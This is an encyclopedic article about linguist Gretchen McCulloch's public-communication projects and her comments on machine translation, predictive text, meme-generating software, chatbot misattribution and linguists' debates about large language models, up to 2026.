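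McCulloch received her award from the Linguistic Society of America in 2021 and posted her acceptance speech on her blog. She wrote in *2021 Year in Review* that three emoji she had proposed with Gawne and the designer Jennifer Daniel were accepted that year into Unicode, the standard for characters on computers and phones. They are a face peeking through its fingers, a hand with the palm up and a hand with the palm down. All three show hand gestures, which fits McCulloch and Gawne's view that emoji work like gestures.

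### A field instead of a celebrity

In April 2021 McCulloch co-organised LingComm21, the first International Conference on Linguistics Communication, which was held online. About half of its just under 200 registrants were on the programme, so it was mainly a meeting of people already doing linguistics communication. LingFest, a set of 12 online events for the public held alongside it, had more than 700 participants in total. The organisers then wrote six blog posts on how to make an online conference more sociable.

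A new committee ran the second conference in February 2023 and invited McCulloch to give the opening keynote. In a summary of that year, she wrote that she was "so pleased" to see the conference in their hands. In the keynote, she set a goal for the next thirty years of giving linguistics as many popular books, podcasts, documentaries and museums as history has. In the excerpt she posted, she argues that linguistics communicators don't compete with each other, because people read more than one book and listen to more than one podcast, but with doomscrolling and opening Netflix without knowing what to watch.

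She also said that the goal wasn't to make one person a celebrity, and that there are quicker ways to get famous, such as posting pictures of a weird-looking pet. She said linguists could get more attention straight away by complaining that some group is ruining the language, and she praised those at the conference for choosing not to.

McCulloch's argument about competition holds better for attention than for money. A fan can listen to five linguistics podcasts but may not want to pay $5 a month for each. McCulloch and Gawne attribute their flat growth in 2022 and 2023 to people having less to spend. Patronage also depends on listeners feeling that they know the hosts, and Gawne is open about using that attachment to ask for support. Part of McCulloch's income depends on listeners being fond of her, even though she may not want to be a celebrity.

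Some of that income funds other people's projects through the LingComm grants, which the hosts started in 2020 and have awarded every two years since. In the fourth round, in 2026, donations let them give out more money than usual, and they matched recipients with volunteer mentors. They also used episode 101 to recommend 101 other places to enjoy linguistics, chosen from hundreds of listener suggestions. The field is still small, and in January 2026 McCulloch was pleased that the mailing list for people who communicate linguistics to the public had passed 100 members.

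Her newest project is a series of zines, small homemade-style booklets that anyone can print on a single sheet of paper, cut and fold. *Lingthusiasm* published the first three in the spring of 2026, after listeners had told the hosts they wanted something to give to friends, family or students. The PDFs are free to copy and share, and come in North American and international paper sizes. One zine is about which shape is bouba and which is kiki, and McCulloch wrote a later one, "Guide to your meat clarinet". That June she ran a workshop in Montreal to teach phonology researchers how to make zines about their own work. For the podcast's tenth anniversary in November, the hosts invited others to make zines for a competition, which Language on the Move announced in *Lingthusiasm Zines Challenge* (2026).

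## Her comments on machine-generated language, up to 2026

McCulloch has commented occasionally on machine-generated text since 2015. Her longest pieces on the subject are a video script, a short magazine piece and one of her Wired columns, all from before chatbots became popular. Since then she has mostly made isolated remarks, and Lingthusiasm's two interviews about language technology mainly present the guests' views.

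### Translation and memes, 2015

McCulloch worked with Tom Scott on the script for "Why Computers Suck at Translation", a video about machine translation that he released on 21 May 2015. Since Scott presents it, it's hard to say which arguments began with her. According to the summary in TheTVDB's *Why Computers Suck At Translation* (2023), machine translation is useful but quickly fails if you try to hold an ordinary conversation with it.

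VoiceTube's *Why Computers Suck At Translation* (2021) has a transcript of the ending, in which Scott says the problem is that speakers rely on intentions, group identity and knowledge they never spell out, not that language is messy, which computers can cope with. For instance, a translator who meets "Wimbledon Tennismatch" has to know that it's an actor. Scott calls trying to build a machine that translates better than a human "a brave idea". The subtitles then include an invitation for volunteer translators to add their names.

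The prediction has not held up well. Google moved its translation service to neural networks the following year, and chatbots now translate among many other tasks. In 2025 both Google and Apple released tools that translate a spoken conversation as it happens, the use the video warned against. Gizmodo's article about the video, *Why Google Translate Will (Probably) Always Suck*, looks even more dated.

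The explanation has held up better, because unstated knowledge still causes errors. Language Log's *Machine translators vs. human translators* describes a program that turned the Italian "il popolo" ("the people") into "the working class" in an article about the workers' movement. The program had used the context, as a human would, and in most such articles its choice would be reasonable. But this article was about the difference between the people and the working class, so the translation ruined the author's argument.

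McCulloch's September 2015 article for Mental Floss, *Can a Computer Make a Meme?*, is about a system that William Yang Wang and Miaomiao Wen built at Carnegie Mellon University. Other researchers already had programs that described pictures, but McCulloch points out that nobody would share "white cat wearing bowtie sits at table" as a meme. A meme caption has to fit the pattern people expect for that picture.

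Wang and Wen's system first ran the picture through Google's reverse image search to get a few keywords. It used these to search 269,473 existing captions, ranked the candidates by comparing features of the text and the image, and chose the top one. It found a pretty good pun for Chemistry Cat and a decent line for Forever Alone, a face used in jokes about loneliness. For a picture of Batman slapping Robin, it chose a caption from an unrelated meme, Overly Attached Girlfriend, that happened to mention both characters.

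McCulloch was impressed, but concluded that "so far" this was only "a machine that'll tell our own memes back to us". That was a fair description of a program that could only pick from a list, but it doesn't fit current chatbots, which can write a new doge caption on request.

### The predictive text column, 2019

Predictive text is software that suggests the next word or phrase while a person types. Phone keyboards usually show three suggestions above the keys. The simplest version counts which words follow which in a large collection of text. Suppose "happy" appears 1,000 times in the collection, followed by "birthday" 300 times, "to" 150 times and "with" 80 times. Someone who types "happy" then sees those three words, and the software treats "birthday" as 30% likely.

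Real keyboards base their suggestions on more than the previous word. They also learn from their owner, so a person who keeps arranging after-work drinks will soon see "hour" suggested after "happy". Quartz's *What is predictive text* compares these suggestions to those in Google's search box, and contrasts them with autocorrect, which acts after a person has made a mistake.

People turned the strip of suggested words into a game. Somebody posts the start of a sentence, and everyone else types it and keeps tapping the suggestions to see what comes out. McCulloch wrote about this game in her Wired column "Predictive text presents the best version of you". Her *February 2019* sums up the column's argument that people had gone from "Damn You Autocorrect", the name of a website that collected embarrassing corrections, to treating the three suggested words as "a sort of wacky but charming oracle".

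One reason for the change may be that autocorrect spoils a message somebody meant to send. In the game, players have nothing particular to say, so the software can't get it wrong, and they can enjoy whatever seems to fit them. The "you" in the title comes partly from the owner's habits and partly from what everyone else types. Keyboard makers also keep most swear words out of the suggestions, which makes this "you" more polite than many of us are.

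Other writers worried about the same mixture. The Dish's *Clicking Our Way To Cliché* (2015) quotes the philosopher Evan Selinger, who feared that software that had learned a person's habits would turn them into a "personalised" cliché, and that we would "give others more algorithm and less of ourselves". In 2019, Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that offers to finish sentences, made the journalist John Seabrook wonder when the machine would start thinking for him. Chokshi (2021) treats Seabrook's question as typical of a moral panic about technology, and objects that questions about technology's effects tend to crowd out all others.

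Researchers have since found some of these effects. In 2020 Kenneth Arnold, Krysta Chauncey and Krzysztof Gajos had people write captions for pictures with and without predictive text. With suggestions, people wrote shorter captions and used fewer words that the system hadn't predicted. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha had 118 people in India and the United States write about topics from their own cultures, some with suggestions from a large language model. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort and moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

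There are signs of an effect on speech too. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues studied recordings of academic talks and podcasts, and found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because some speakers may have been reading from scripts written with a chatbot, and others may have picked up the words from colleagues.

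These results support Selinger more than the title of McCulloch's column. If suggestions make an Indian writer sound more American, they present a version of somebody else. But the participants were trying to write something of their own, while McCulloch was writing about people who deliberately gave up control for fun, so the experiments don't test whether the game is charming. The 2025 suggestions also came from a much more capable system than a 2019 phone keyboard, one that could complete a thought as well as a phrase.

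### Janelle Shane and the robot hosts, 2020

In February 2019 McCulloch's selected tweets also included "The Old Irish version of English", a phrase from a neural net's attempt at linguistics. A neural net is a program that learns patterns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, instead of following written rules. Janelle Shane gave such programs silly tasks as a hobby, like inventing ice cream flavours, and blogged about the results. McCulloch and Gawne interviewed her for a *Lingthusiasm* episode released on 17 January 2020.

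*Lingthusiasm Episode 40*, the announcement on Shane's site AI Weirdness, explains why silly tasks are worth taking seriously. A machine's mistakes in naming ice cream or spotting giraffes in photographs can help people understand how similar systems work on more serious jobs. The three also discussed the ethics of trusting algorithms.

Shane helped the hosts run a large neural net on more than 70 *Lingthusiasm* transcripts to see how the show would sound with robots as hosts. According to Lingthusiasm's *Making machines learn language*, this part became so long and funny that they made it a separate episode. They performed the funniest generated scripts as a dramatic reading.

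Shane said that AI humour needs a lot of human help, because a person has to go through the output and choose the best examples. This was also true of the robot hosts. Three people with a good sense of what is funny chose the material for the dramatic reading, so listeners couldn't judge from it how well the program usually wrote. McCulloch and Shane stayed in touch, and in January 2023 they signed copies of their books that they found in a bookshop in Boulder, Colorado.

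### Words credited to David Crystal, 2023

McCulloch's most personal complaint about AI was that one had attributed her words to the British linguist David Crystal. She said she was a fan of Crystal, who "obviously bears no responsibility for this", but that "having my words misattributed to him by an AI is…not great". The remark appears in her review of 2023 and probably dates from February, a month or so after the bookshop visit, since her selected tweets for that month include "Misattribution by AI".

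She doesn't name the system, but chatbots often make this kind of error, partly because of how they produce text. Chatbots run on large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce it. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, in a passage. The training software compares these probabilities with the word that actually comes next and adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make that word a little more likely. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text.

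To write an answer, the software picks one of the more likely words, adds it to the text, and has the model predict again. Companies also train the model further to answer questions instead of merely continuing them. The process resembles the predictive text game, except that the model uses far more of the preceding text and software, rather than a person, picks each word.

*New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's misinformation journal, traces AI "hallucinations" (plausible but false output) partly to this reliance on likely words. Crystal's name is likely to appear beside a sentence about online language. He published *Language and the Internet* in 2001, years before McCulloch earned her first linguistics degree, and has written many other popular books. A model that associates his name with the subject can attribute a sentence to him without any record of who wrote it. Letting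 a chatbot search the web reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them.

A wrong name can also spread if people copy it from the chatbot and others copy it from them. In 2026 McCulloch listed "the Woozle effect" among her favourite new phrases. It refers to people widely citing a source for a claim it doesn't support. She wasn't writing about AI there, but the phrase fits what could happen to her sentence.

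Her review of 2023 also links to a post titled "Is this SALAMI intelligent?" SALAMI is a joke acronym that the Italian technologist Stefano Quintarelli proposed as a replacement for "AI". It stands for "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", and the idea is that people would feel sillier asking whether a salami has feelings. McCulloch listed the post without comment, so it is unclear whether she agrees with it.

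### Emily Bender on the podcast, 2024

Gawne hosted *Lingthusiasm*'s November 2024 interview with Emily M. Bender without McCulloch. Bender is a linguistics professor at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of claims about AI. Her opinions in the interview are not evidence of McCulloch's.

Bender contrasted two ways of getting a computer to produce sentences, then contrasted both with what people do. The first is to write the rules by hand, which is known as grammar engineering. In Carnegie Council's *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender*, she describes this as "basically getting computers to diagram sentences". Bender (2024) presents the Grammar Matrix, a tool for this work. A linguist fills in a questionnaire about a language, and the program combines the answers with a core grammar to make a grammar of that language.

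The other way is to train a computer on existing sentences and have it predict what is likely to come next. People, unlike either kind of program, connect words to things in the world. "Very candle", from McCulloch's work on doge, shows the difference:

| | How it deals with "very candle" |
|---|---|
| Hand-written grammar | Rejects it, because a linguist has written a rule that "very" goes with adjectives and adverbs |
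| Statistical model | Rates it as unlikely in most text, but much likelier after a few doge captions |
| Person | Has seen candles, and finds it funny that a dog should be thinking this |

A grammar engineer can point to the rule that excludes "very candle", but somebody has to write every rule, and would have to write more to allow doge phrases. A statistical model can learn doge from examples. The Lingthusiasm episode *Helping computers decode sentences* (2024) explains that such a model only associates words with other words, which can give "the appearance of understanding". The model can therefore make mistakes that are "hilariously implausible from a human perspective, just as plausible from the computer's".

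That description fits a model trained only on text. Many current models also learn from pictures and sound, so they can connect the word "candle" with photographs of candles. People disagree about whether this counts as connecting words to the world, since the model still has no experience of lighting a candle or being burned by one.

Other language researchers are more interested in what we can learn from the models. Morten Christiansen discussed this in *Consequences of Language*, an episode of another linguistics podcast, Because Language. Many linguists, following Noam Chomsky, have held that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar, because they couldn't learn it all from what they hear. In a 2023 paper, Christiansen and two colleagues argued that large language models count against this, since they produce grammatical sentences without a built-in grammar. Steven Piantadosi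 went further that year, and took the models' success as a reason to doubt Chomsky's whole approach.

A common reply is that a large model trains on trillions of words, while a child may hear tens of millions in the first several years. The models therefore show that a learner can get grammar from enough text, but not that children can do so with far less. Researchers have been training models on child-sized amounts of text to narrow this gap.

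Bender and Christiansen disagree less than it first appears. Christiansen's argument is about grammar, and his paper concedes that the models have clear limitations with meaning, which is Bender's main concern. A model could learn English word order from text alone without learning anything about the things the words refer to, such as candles.

Bender's objection to the term "AI" itself is weaker. Bender (2026) argues that the term lumps together separate systems for tasks like folding proteins, playing chess, translating and answering questions, and so helps companies sell the idea of one flexible machine. This is a useful warning about protein folding and chatbots, which do rely on different systems. But translating and answering questions no longer require separate systems, since a single chatbot does both.

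Gawne and Bender also discussed the labour behind large language models and the "Bender Rule", that researchers should name the language they are studying even when it's English. McCulloch's interests come closest to Bender's here. Her selected tweets for February 2019 included one imagining language tools that treated English as the "marginally-supported edge case", and that spring she wrote the Wired column about how coding favours people who know English. Both the tweet and the column are about who can use the technology rather than whether it understands anything.

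### Transcripts and animals, 2026

In the spring of 2026 McCulloch warned listeners that some podcast apps were trying to charge for their own AI transcripts of *Lingthusiasm*. "Don't be fooled!" she wrote, and pointed them to the show's free transcripts, which she called "genuine human-made way-more-likely-to-be-accurate". She gave no error rates, but a linguistics podcast is unusually hard to transcribe because the hosts use technical terms, make isolated speech sounds and say odd sentences on purpose. Software that favours likely words will tend to replace these with more ordinary language. McCulloch (2024) noted in *Jan, Feb, & Mar 2024* that the show's transcriber, Sarah Dopierala, can use her linguistics training to write down the phonetic symbols.

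McCulloch has made no known public statements about AI alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), the dangers of advanced AI, or how governments should regulate it.

That July she and Gawne hosted an episode called "Using tech to chat with bonobos, dogs, and whales". The technology is often much simpler than a chatbot. Researchers have taught bonobos to point to symbols on a board, and some dog owners train their pets to press buttons that play recorded words. Researchers use machine learning to look for patterns in recordings of whale calls. Their problem is harder than the one in Scott's video, because a person translating Italian can ask an Italian speaker what "il popolo" means.
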